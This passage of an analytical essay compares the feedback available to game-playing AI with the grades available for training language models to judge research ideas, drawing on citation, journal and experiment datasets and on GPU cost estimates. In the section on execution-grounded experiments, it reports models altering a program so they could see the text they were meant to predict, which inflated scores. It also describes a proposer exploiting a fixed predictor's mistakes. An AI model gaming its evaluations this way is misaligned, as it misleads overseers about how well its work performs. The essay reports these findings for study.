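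Researchers get feedback on smaller decisions much more often. If we assume a researcher runs two experiments and reads five papers a week, for 48 weeks a year, they would see 2,880 results from their own experiments and at least 7,200 from papers over the same thirty years. A career might therefore contain about 10,000 graded outcomes, and roughly one in a hundred would concern the choice of a project.

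Most of the 10,000 also teach little. A reader usually learns an idea and its result together, and so has made no prediction for the result to correct. A failed experiment may reflect a programming error rather than a bad idea.

### Learning from citations

Tong and colleagues paired papers from the same subfield and period and trained models to pick the one with more citations. The models received only titles, abstracts and publication dates. A pair qualified for training if the more cited paper led by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own count, so a pair with 20 and 12 citations qualified but one with 100 and 80 did not. A pool of 2.1 million papers yielded 720,341 pairs, about 83% of them in physics (calculated). Each pair's label is one bit, so the labels total about 90 kilobytes (calculated).

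The training resembles the method used for games. For each pair, the model writes eight answers with its reasoning, and each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average of the eight scores takes the place of a value function. If six answers are right, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73 (calculated). If all eight are right, the model learns nothing from the pair.

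The main test used 1,000 other pairs with wider gaps of at least 32 citations and at least 50%. A model scored a point only if it picked the right paper in both orders of presentation. Random answers would score 25%, and a model that always chose the first paper would score zero.

Training raised the score of a 30-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen3 from 69.7% to 82.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, without this training, scored 81.6%. Each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points (calculated), so the test doesn't show that the trained model is better. GPT-5.4 scored higher in computer science (87.5% to 83.5%) and lower in physics and mathematics.

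Tong and colleagues report that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training pairs, which means that each doubling of the data added a similar amount. They also trained versions on the 75,530 computer science pairs alone, about a tenth of the total, which gives another way to check the value of more data:

| Model | Untrained | Trained on 75,530 pairs | Trained on 720,341 pairs |
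|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 58.1% | 68.9% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 69.7% | 76.4% | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 50.2% | 72.2% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 58.2% | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 63.5% | 81.8% | 81.5% |

These are accuracies across all fields. The Qwen3 models benefited from the other nine tenths of the data, but the two largest Qwen2.5 models gained almost nothing from it. Even in physics, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 79.1% without training on any physics pairs and 79.4% after training on nearly 600,000, so most of what it learned was not specific to a field. Some of it was probably how to answer consistently, since the smallest Qwen2.5 model scored 5.3% before training, far below what random answers would score.

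On 904 pairs of papers from 2025, published after the training papers, training raised the accuracy of the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 71.7% to 83.1%. The citation counts dated from July 2026, so these papers had only about 7 to 19 months to attract citations (calculated). The base model might already have been exposed to information about some of the papers, but training also raised accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4% on 194 pairs published after the base model's release.

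Tong and colleagues then used a trained judge to reward another model for proposing research ideas, which nobody carried out. A panel of three language models, instructed to predict which ideas would attract more citations, preferred the new model's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. The rate was 73.0% when an untrained judge provided the rewards, so training the judge on citation data accounted for a fairly small part of the gain.

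### Learning from journals

Gong and colleagues used journal prestige as the grade. Experts sorted the journals of eight social sciences into four tiers, and models predicted a paper's tier from a short pitch containing only its research question and theory. The training sets held 4,479 papers in management and between 2,094 and 5,593 in each of the other fields. Training one small commercial model cost about $10 per field.

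The best trained model in each field scored from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. Untrained frontier models averaged about 32%, and guessing would give 25%. The trained models also tended to be more confident when they were right, so an editor could use their confidence to decide which pitches needed a closer look.

In management, 48 journal editors and editorial board members rated the same 120 pitches as the models, with about three ratings per pitch. Their majority verdict was right on 41.6% of the pitches without a tied vote, compared with 59.2% for the best trained model. Agreement among the human raters, who also included 174 junior researchers, was barely above chance (kappa of 0.03 to 0.05), while the trained models agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.50 to 0.60.

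This comparison favours the models, which were trained on thousands of pitches in the same format, with the right answers. The editors had no such training, and they can normally also read a paper's methods and results. Still, the models' success shows that a research question contains information about where the paper will appear.

It is less clear whether that information is about quality. Top journals and minor ones may publish on different topics, and a model could learn to recognise the topics. Gong and colleagues reply that three different models all learned the task and did well in broadly the same fields. This suggests a signal in the data rather than a quirk of one model, but the same would happen if all three had learned to recognise topics.

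### Which of two AI ideas works better

Wen and colleagues graded their models on something closer to the result of a game. The models read descriptions of two methods, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety rules, and predicted which one did better on most of a set of at least three standard tests. The results for both methods came from the same paper, because different papers may test methods under different conditions.

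Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it summaries of related papers. Its accuracy on 1,585 later pairs rose from about 52% to 77%. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5-turbo only from 45.0% to 53.7%, so the examples seem to have mainly helped a model that already knew a lot about recent AI research. Training GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning gave no improvement.

As a human baseline, five experts judged each of 45 pairs on topics they knew, spending about nine minutes per judgment. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance, and the trained model was right on 29 (64.4%). Using only the most accurate expert on each topic, identified afterward, gives 27 correct. The model's lead over the majority vote is about 1.5 standard errors (calculated), which is suggestive but not conclusive.

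The scoring was stricter for the model, which had to be right in both orders to get credit for a pair, while the experts judged each pair once. This rule may also make the untrained models look worse than they were. Wen and colleagues describe them as no better than random guessing, but random answers would score 25% under this rule. If a model answered consistently on 80% of pairs (an assumed figure), an overall score of 52% would mean it was right on 65% of those pairs.

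Errors in the labels limit what a model can learn. When Wen and colleagues had people check the test set, the share of wrong labels fell from 11% in the first round to 2.5% in the last. A yes-or-no label that is wrong with probability *e* carries at most

1 + *e* log₂ *e* + (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*) bits,

which is 0.50 bits at 11% and 0.83 bits at 2.5% (calculated). They did not check the 6,000 training pairs by hand, so those labels may have been closer to the lower figure.

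A much smaller model can learn a similar task. Training on the leaderboard dataset, which has 11,488 pairs including 869 for testing, raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 20.1% to 77.1%, while GPT-5 scored 61.1%. The trained model was more accurate when the two methods' scores were further apart. It was right on 70.9% of pairs with a gap of about one standard deviation, and on about 85% with a gap of two or three.

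The skill transferred only partly. All the training pairs came from language processing. On 705 pairs from other areas, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the same model scored 45.7%, about level with GPT-5. A version trained to explain its choices scored 67.5% on test pairs from Wen and colleagues. Its explanations were often superficial, and some claimed one idea was better because it was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates.

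### Learning from completed experiments

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects records of 2,653 experiments on training and running language models. Each record describes a starting system, a change to it and the resulting gain or loss. The experiments used 171,862 GPU-hours, an average of 65 each, with averages by type of experiment ranging from 16 for tests of running speed to 407 for training on programming problems (calculated).

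Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 records of past experiments in its prompt, without retraining it, and asked it to predict the effects of changes it had not seen. They measured how well the predicted ranking matched the real one, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Across five projects, the records raised the average score from 0.506 to 0.774. In the project with the fewest records, 34 experiments raised the score from 0.48 to 0.62.

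The records mattered more than the choice of model. In one project, 13 language models scored between −0.36 and 0.62 without records and between 0.64 and 0.90 with them, so the weakest model with records beat the strongest model without them. Letting one model reason for much longer raised its score only from 0.609 to 0.648, while giving it the records raised it to 0.892.

A language model that already knows the field can thus learn from a few hundred graded outcomes. But what it learns applies mainly to one project, because all the experiments in a project change the same starting system. When the records came from other projects, the average rose less, from 0.628 to 0.729.

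Experience from past projects can mislead. Muon, an algorithm for adjusting a network during training, had mostly helped in the other projects, so a simple method that looked up similar past experiments predicted that a variant of Muon would improve a further project's results by 0.018. The variant made them worse by 0.036 because that project already used Muon. Claude, without any records of past experiments, predicted that the variant would worsen them by 0.035, presumably because it took the starting system into account.

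*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) provides a similar collection of 288 ideas with measured results. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model trained on records of machine-learning programs to predict a program's score or why it will fail. The model was worst at predicting which programs would run out of time.

Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much of an experiment's result is predictable. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments and divided each error by the typical change between earlier experiments in the same series. If scores usually change by 2 points and a prediction misses by 1, the error is 0.5. Repeating the last score as the prediction gave an average error of 0.608. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211, because the same experiment doesn't always give the same score. The best models have closed about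 half the gap between these two figures, which puts their error at about 0.41 (calculated).

They also compared how well models and people choose experiments. On eight machine-learning problems, 24 experts and 20 models proposed experiments for the same programming assistant to run. Without special training on these problems, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The experts were more careful in some ways. The strongest began by measuring how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while another leading model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment.

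These problems gave quick, clear feedback, and neither the experts nor the models had to decide which problem was worth working on. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the two models they tested became about half as efficient, although four problems are too few to establish the size of the drop.

### Learning one researcher's taste

Researchers can disagree about an idea even when they agree on its strengths. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this by rating proposals on six criteria, including novelty and generality, and learning how much weight each researcher gives them. Suppose proposal A is two levels ahead of B in novelty and one level behind in generality. A researcher with weights of 0.5 for novelty and 0.3 for generality prefers A, since 2 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.7. A researcher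 with weights of 0.1 and 0.6 prefers B, since 2 × 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.4.

Seven quantum researchers each compared 25 pairs of proposals, 15 for training and 10 for testing. The final system scored 0.693 and the next best method 0.642, on a measure that requires consistent answers and gives more weight to choices the researcher was sure of. With only 70 test comparisons, this lead could be due to chance (calculated).

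Most of the system's accuracy came from a general model of preferences, which scored 0.680 before learning anything about the individual. The 15 comparisons added 0.013, or about one more correct answer in 70 (calculated). In another run with a smaller language model, the score rose from 0.538 with no personal feedback to 0.648 after 13 comparisons, then fell to 0.613 after 15. Fan and colleagues do report pairs on which two researchers made opposite choices and the personal version predicted more of those choices correctly than the general model did.

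Such preferences are quick to collect, but like a mentor's verdict, they are opinions, not results. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to make them more reliable by having experienced AI safety researchers discuss their disagreements and by keeping only labels the researchers felt strongly about. They still estimate that people agree on only 77% of the 92 remaining pairs. If 23% of such labels were wrong, each would carry at most 0.22 bits of information (calculated). Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports on models trained on a larger set of opinions, in which scientists rated AI-generated hypotheses.

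### Popularity and missing failures

Critics commonly object that citations reward popularity. Gong and colleagues add that citations take years to build up, depend on the prestige of the journal and the authors' contacts, and are not available to a reviewer deciding whether an idea is worth pursuing. *TastyBench*, an early research update, used the rate at which papers gather citations to measure taste. It reported that frontier models were quite bad at predicting this rate and suggested that the measure itself might be flawed.

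To test some of these alternative explanations, Tong and colleagues built 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer science professor, which removes much of the effect of a famous name or university. Another 245 pairs matched papers closely by topic. Training still improved both Qwen3 models by 8.3 to 11.8 points on these tests, so fame and topic can't explain the whole gain.

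Training also improved the larger Qwen3's accuracy at predicting peer-review scores, from 76.8% to 88.5% on 611 pairs of submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Reviewers score a submission before most of its citations exist, so this is better evidence that the model learned something besides popularity. But the test used only papers near the top and bottom of each year's ratings, with a typical gap of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the model judges the ordinary submissions in between, which are harder to judge.

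Another transfer test fits the popularity explanation just as well. Training on citations raised the same model's accuracy at predicting online attention, such as news coverage and social media posts, from 78.1% to 86.3%. A model that had learned which titles and abstracts attract readers would improve in the same way. In biology, the trained model judged only 9 more of 160 pairs correctly (calculated). Tong and colleagues accept that their controls can't remove every bias in citations, and that some important papers go unnoticed for years.

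Missing failures are harder to correct for. Suppose researchers try 100 ideas of one kind, of which 50 work, and 100 of another kind, of which 10 work. If they publish only the successes, the record shows 50 successes out of 50 and 10 out of 10. A model trained on that record could learn that the first kind appears more often, but not that it is five times as likely to work.

Each dataset leaves out some of these failures. Citation data include papers that failed in the sense that few people cited them, but not work that was never finished or posted. Journal tiers include papers that a better journal rejected, but only if another journal accepted them. In comparisons taken from research papers, the losing method is usually an older one that researchers set out to beat, so a model could score well by favouring whichever method looks newer.

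Wen and colleagues checked for this shortcut and found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not lead the model to pick them either. They then had a language model propose hundreds of other possible shortcuts, such as preferring more mathematical ideas, and tested 289 of them. The trained model averaged 81.3% accuracy on pairs where the shortcut gave the right answer and 68.5% where it gave the wrong one, so it relied on such features only partly.

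These checks cannot recover ideas that nobody published. The direct remedy is to choose a set of ideas in advance and test all of them. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had AI agents propose and rank 415 small experiments, then had a separate program attempt every one. The agents' first choices matched the judges' most valued experiment more often than random picks did, but Kanke could not show that they beat taking whichever experiment the agent had written down first. The judges were also language models, so their verdicts on value are not independent results.

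Wen and colleagues used a similar set of 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had already carried out for an earlier study. Removing ties left 33 ideas to compare with existing methods. The trained model picked the winner for 21 of them (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time (calculated). Each idea had taken 103 hours on average to carry out, so all 35 took about 3,600 hours (calculated).

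## How large the gap between games and research is, and whether new experiments could close it

The largest of the research datasets contains 720,341 pairs of papers, which Tong and colleagues labelled by citation count. Ataraxos, the Stratego program, finished 163 million games in training, or about 230 for each pair. OpenAI Five played an estimated 526 million games of Dota 2, or about 730 for each pair. The smaller datasets and a single researcher's career leave much larger gaps:

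| Source of grades | Graded outcomes | KataGo games per outcome (calculated) | Ataraxos games per outcome (calculated) | OpenAI Five games per outcome (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation pairs | 720,341 | 6 | 230 | 730 |
| Pairs of ideas with published test scores | 19,000 | 220 | 8,600 | 28,000 |
| Everything a researcher sees in a career | 10,000 (assumed) | 420 | 16,000 | 53,000 |
| Completed experiments | 4,500 | 930 | 36,000 | 120,000 |
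| Projects a researcher chooses in a career | 120 (assumed) | 35,000 | 1.4 million | 4.4 million |

The career figures come from the earlier estimates for thirty years of work. Even if the researcher finished twice as many projects, Ataraxos would have played about 700,000 games for each project (calculated).

The ratio depends on the game as much as on the dataset. DeepNash, an earlier Stratego program, played about 7,600 times as many games as there are citation pairs, while a backgammon network reached a strong intermediate level after only 200,000 games, fewer than the number of pairs. OpenAI Five's total includes a lot of play with poor settings, and Rerun became stronger than OpenAI Five with about 120 games per pair (ratios calculated).

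Counting a game and a citation pair as one outcome each makes sense for the final result, which provides at most one bit in both cases. But Ataraxos also made 208 billion moves, or about 290,000 for each citation pair (calculated), and its value function let it learn from many of those moves before the game ended. A citation pair provides only one comparison, with no information about the decisions that went into either paper.

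### Why the ratio misleads

The rules of a game always give the right result, while research labels are sometimes wrong. If a yes-or-no label is wrong with probability *e*, the average difference a learner sees between better and worse ideas shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2*e*. To be equally confident, it needs more examples by a factor of roughly

1 / (1 − 2*e*)².

Wen and colleagues found 11% of their test labels wrong in the first round of checking. If citation labels had that error rate, the gap would grow by a factor of 1.6, from 230 to 370. At 23%, roughly how often researchers disagreed in the *TASTE* study, it would grow by a factor of 3.4, to 780 (both factors and the resulting gaps are calculated). These estimates cover only random errors. If citations consistently favour fashionable topics, more pairs will teach a model the same bias more thoroughly.

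A more serious problem is that other people chose which ideas went into the record. In self-play, a program that starts to overrate a move plays it more often, loses, and corrects the mistake. A fixed record can't correct a model that overrates a new idea, because nobody has tried the idea. Even OpenAI Five, which could always play more games, learned more slowly when it reused data.

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much less accurate a predictor became as another model was trained to score well on its predictions. One language model proposed changes to how small language models are built and trained. A second model read 100 records of real experiments and predicted how much each change would help, and training rewarded the first model for proposals with high predictions. Early in training, the predictor ranked 72% of pairs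 of proposals correctly. By step 128 it ranked only 37% correctly, which is worse than guessing.

In another version, Lin and colleagues occasionally ran the proposals that the predictor rated highest and added the results to its records. The predictor's accuracy then stayed at 61% or above.

The fixed version fell below chance because training favoured the proposals that the predictor overrated. For example, the predictor forecast that changing the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts a network during training) would improve a model called NanoChat, but the change made it worse. With fixed records, the share of NanoChat proposals using this change rose from 30% to 79% by step 64. In the version with new results, real tests of the change entered the records and its share fell to 8%.

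It also mattered which proposals they ran. Lin and colleagues compared three ways of using 200 real experiments, measuring the average gain in thousandths of a bit per byte (a measure of how well a language model predicts text):

| How the second 100 experiments were chosen | Average gain (published) |
|---|---|
| The current model's highest-rated proposals | 17.1 |
| Random experiments, added before training | 14.8 |
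| Random proposals from the current model | 10.8 |

New results from the current model were useful only when they tested the proposals that training was about to reinforce.

Tong and colleagues' idea-proposing model also learned from a judge with a fixed record. Without real tests of the model's ideas, we can't tell whether it, too, learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

The ratio can also overstate the gap, because most of the game programs started with no knowledge, while language models start with some. GPT-5.4, for example, nearly matched the best trained judge without training on any of the citation pairs.

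AlphaStar also started from a fixed record, 971,000 human games, which is about a third more than the number of citation pairs (calculated). Imitating those games made it a strong amateur player, but reaching Grandmaster took an estimated 59 million games of self-play per agent. Each recorded game shows thousands of a player's decisions in order, so AlphaStar's record held much more information than a list of the more-cited paper in each pair.

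It is also unclear how much a larger research record would help. Increasing the number of citation pairs from 75,530 to 720,341 raised the accuracy of the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 by about 1.9 points per doubling. If that continued, 230 times as many pairs would raise its accuracy to about 98% (both calculated), although errors in the labels would probably stop the gains sooner. But the largest Qwen2.5 model gained nothing from the extra pairs.

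### Getting new grades by running experiments

*The Ideation-Execution Gap*, a 2025 study, recruited skilled researchers to carry out ideas from both people and language models. It says this takes a lot of effort, time and computing, and suggests two alternatives, agents that carry out ideas automatically and models that use past experiments to predict results. Researchers had built both kinds of system by 2026.

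In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a written idea into an experimental result. A language model proposes a change to a training program, a coding model writes ten versions of the code, and a cluster runs the first version that fits into the existing program. The researchers used the system to look for a better method of training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems and a faster way to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed level of accuracy.

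The experiments tested two ways of learning from results. In the search runs, the model saw earlier ideas and their scores and proposed new ones, but its parameters didn't change. The reinforcement learning runs used the scores to update the parameters of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Method and problem | Ideas tried | Computing per idea | Result (published) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, maths | 500 per model | one GPU for a fixed time | best accuracy rose from 48.0% to 69.4% |
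| Search, training speed | 800 per model | up to 3.3 GPU-hours (calculated) | best time fell from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes |
| Reinforcement learning, maths | 10,240 (calculated) | one GPU for a fixed time | average accuracy rose from 25.3% to 34.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, training speed | 8,704 (calculated) | up to 3.3 GPU-hours (calculated) | average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246 |

The search results show that a few hundred experiments can produce real improvements. In maths, the system's best idea slightly beat the best student in a Stanford course, who reached 68.8%, but that lead means little because the highest of 500 scores is likely to be a lucky one. In the other problem, the best human solution took 2.1 minutes, about nine times faster than the system's best (calculated).

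Reinforcement learning used more than ten times as many experiments, but it improved only the average idea, not the best idea in each round. Even after training, the average maths idea scored below the unchanged program's 48.0%, partly because ideas that failed to run counted as zero.

The model mostly learned to make safe proposals. In the training-speed problem, two simple ideas accounted for 51 of 128 proposals at the start and 119 at the end. Ideas that followed longer reasoning more often failed to run, so the model also learned to reason less. A researcher looking for one breakthrough would want a model that makes many bad proposals and one excellent one.

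Experiments are also a less reliable measure of success than the rules of a game. During development, models several times changed the program so that it could see the text it was supposed to predict, which improved the score but nothing else. Si and colleagues had to rewrite the evaluation to prevent this. Results also depended on which model wrote the code. Claude Sonnet 4.5's maths ideas ran 84% of the time when it wrote the code itself, but only 42% of the time when GPT-5 wrote it.

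Lin and colleagues reduced the number of real experiments by predicting most results. Their main training run produced about 24,600 proposals but used only 200 real experiments, at about $200 each. Running every proposal at that price would have cost about $4.9 million (calculated), compared with the $40,100 they spent on experiments and predictions. They estimate that a similar run on larger models, with 25,600 experiments of 45 GPU-hours each, would cost over $16 million.

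The trained model's proposals improved the target models by an average of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte, compared with 6.5 for OpenAI's GPT-6-sol. But the trained model did better than GPT-6-sol in only 57% of 60 test cases, and in 52% when GPT-6-sol could read 300 past experiments. Its higher average therefore came largely from a few big successes, and 39% of its proposals made the target model worse. Its lead was clearer on diffusion models, which generate text by a different method, but that test had only 18 cases.

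Training directly on 300 past experiments lowered the average gain from −7.9 to −12.2 or −23.0, depending on the method. A few hundred grades were useful as evidence for a predictor but not as examples to imitate.

Wang and colleagues used predictions to choose experiments rather than to train a model. In each of eight rounds, a language model saw 16 new ideas for improving a small language model and picked three to test from those still available. When it had records of 244 earlier experiments on the same system, the best idea it found brought a gain 15.8% larger than when it had no records. With records from other systems, the gain was 11.6% larger than with none. An archive of old experiments can therefore make a small number of new ones more productive.

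Relying on predictions alone is riskier. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) describes training an agent on results predicted by the language model the agent is built on, and warns that these predictions can differ from real results. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) recommends keeping real experiments as a check and passing uncertain cases to an experiment or a person.

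In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a model can try many proofs and get reliable feedback on each without running a physical experiment. This is the closest research comes to the scoring of a game. But the checker doesn't assess whether a theorem was worth proving, and a failed attempt doesn't show that the theorem is false or the approach hopeless.

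### What 163 million experiments would cost

Most experiments on language models need GPUs, and the rental price has been rising. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to more than $2 by late January 2026 and $2.35 by March. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for completed rentals in mid-October 2026 and a median advertised price of $3.53. These prices are for different kinds of rental, so they do not form a single trend.

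At $2 an hour, running a five-minute experiment on one GPU for each of Ataraxos's games would cost

163 million × 5/60 hours × $2 ≈ $27 million.

| Experiment | GPU-hours each | 163 million at $2 an hour (calculated) | 163 million at $2.74 an hour (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes on one GPU | 0.083 | $27 million | $37 million |
| 25 minutes on eight GPUs, as in Si and colleagues' training-speed problem | 3.3 | $1.1 billion | $1.5 billion |
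| The average experiment in Wang and colleagues' collection | 65 | $21 billion | $29 billion |
| A week on eight GPUs | 1,344 | $440 billion | $600 billion |

A large AI company could afford the five-minute experiments. They would take about 1,550 GPUs running for a year, while the week-long experiments would take about 25 million (both calculated). Nobody could rent 25 million GPUs at the prices in the table. When SemiAnalysis looked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had no capacity left.

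Even five-minute experiments are expensive compared with games. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, or about 20,000 games per dollar. At $2.74 an hour, a dollar buys about four five-minute experiments (calculated).

The table also leaves out the cost of thinking up and programming the experiments. For very short experiments, writing the code could easily cost more than running it. If each experiment took $1 of language-model use to think up and program (an assumed figure), that would add $163 million, more than four times the GPU cost of the five-minute experiments.

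Spending more money also can't eliminate all the waiting. Ataraxos trained for about 42,000 rounds, each using the policy from the previous round. If every round had to wait for an experiment, training would take about five months with five-minute experiments and about 800 years with week-long ones (both calculated), no matter how many GPUs ran at once. Training on research would therefore have to use far fewer rounds. Si and colleagues used 68 for the training-speed problem, which would take about 16 months with week-long experiments (calculated).

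However, there is no reason to aim for 163 million specifically. Matching KataGo's 4.2 million games would cost about $960,000 with five-minute experiments at $2.74 an hour, or $15 billion with week-long ones. Matching the number of citation pairs would cost about $160,000 or $2.7 billion (all calculated). The length of the experiments affects the cost far more than the choice between these targets.

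### Whether short experiments teach judgment about long ones

An experiment lasting a week on eight GPUs uses about 16,000 times as much computing as a five-minute experiment on one GPU (calculated). If judgment learned from short experiments also worked for long ones, most of that computing would be unnecessary.

The best evidence that this can work is *AutoLLMResearch* (Guo, Chawla and colleagues, 2026). It collected the results of experiments that had taken over a million GPU-hours, so that a model could "run" one within seconds by looking up its result. The model learned from experiments that used less compute, then had up to five tries to find good settings for ones that used more, with up to 7 billion parameters or 20 billion tokens of training text.

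Training reduced the average regret of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 0.247 to 0.035. Regret is the distance from the best result, on a scale where 0 is the best that any method found and 1 is the worst. The model could not have achieved this by memorising good settings, because in two of the four tasks the resource-intensive experiments offered different settings from the less intensive ones.

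Copying the best settings from small experiments did worse, because the best settings change with size. In one set of records, the best learning rate was 0.00195 for a model with 268 million parameters and 0.00069 for one with 429 million. The trained model had learned to look for such trends. The trained model chose 0.00195 for a model with 536 million parameters and ten times as much training text, while the untrained version chose 0.0055 and got a slightly worse result.

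An invented example shows why the trend matters. Suppose two training methods have these losses (lower is better) after *t* hours:

- Method A: 3.0 + 0.5/√*t*
- Method B: 2.9 + 0.8/√*t*

After one hour, A leads with a score of 3.5 against B's 3.7 (lower is better). The methods are level after nine hours, and after 100 hours B leads with 2.98 against A's 3.05. A model trained only on one-hour experiments would learn to choose A, and more of them would only make it more confident. Adding four-hour experiments would reveal that A's lead had shrunk from 0.20 to 0.05, which is a good reason to suspect that B would eventually win.

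Whether short experiments are good value therefore depends on whether their errors are random or follow a pattern. Suppose the method that wins a short experiment also wins the long one 70% of the time. If the other 30% of results are random errors, then by the earlier formula about six short experiments provide as much information as one long one (calculated), which makes them good value at 1/16,000 of the price. If the errors follow a pattern, such as favouring methods that improve quickly at first, running more short experiments will not correct them.

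Other studies have tested easier kinds of transfer. Wang and colleagues predicted results for each of five small language models using only records from the other four. When choosing three ideas out of 16, using the records cut by an average of 52% the gain lost by missing the best idea, though the choices for one model, Marin, got slightly worse. Lin and colleagues trained a model without any experiments on the Qwen3 family. Its proposals still improved Qwen3 models by 53.7 thousandths of a bit per byte, compared with 21.6 for GPT-6-sol with past records. Both results show that judgment can carry over to a different system, but not that it carries over to a much larger one.

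Si and colleagues say their best ideas might not work at a larger scale or on other data, which they did not test. Guo and colleagues did test larger experiments, but the model only had to choose settings such as learning rates, the number of layers and the mix of training data. An original idea may have no equivalent in a small experiment. Five minutes is enough to compare two learning rates, but no short experiment can show whether a research problem will still matter in five years.

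It would be cheaper to train mostly on short experiments and run a few long ones as a check, much as Lin and colleagues checked their predictor with real results. A hundred week-long experiments, each on eight GPUs, would cost about $370,000 at $2.74 per GPU-hour (calculated). Lin and colleagues' predictor needed only 100 new results during training, but those came from the same kind of experiment it was predicting. A predictor trained mostly on short experiments might need many more, because the long experiments use 16,000 times as much computing.
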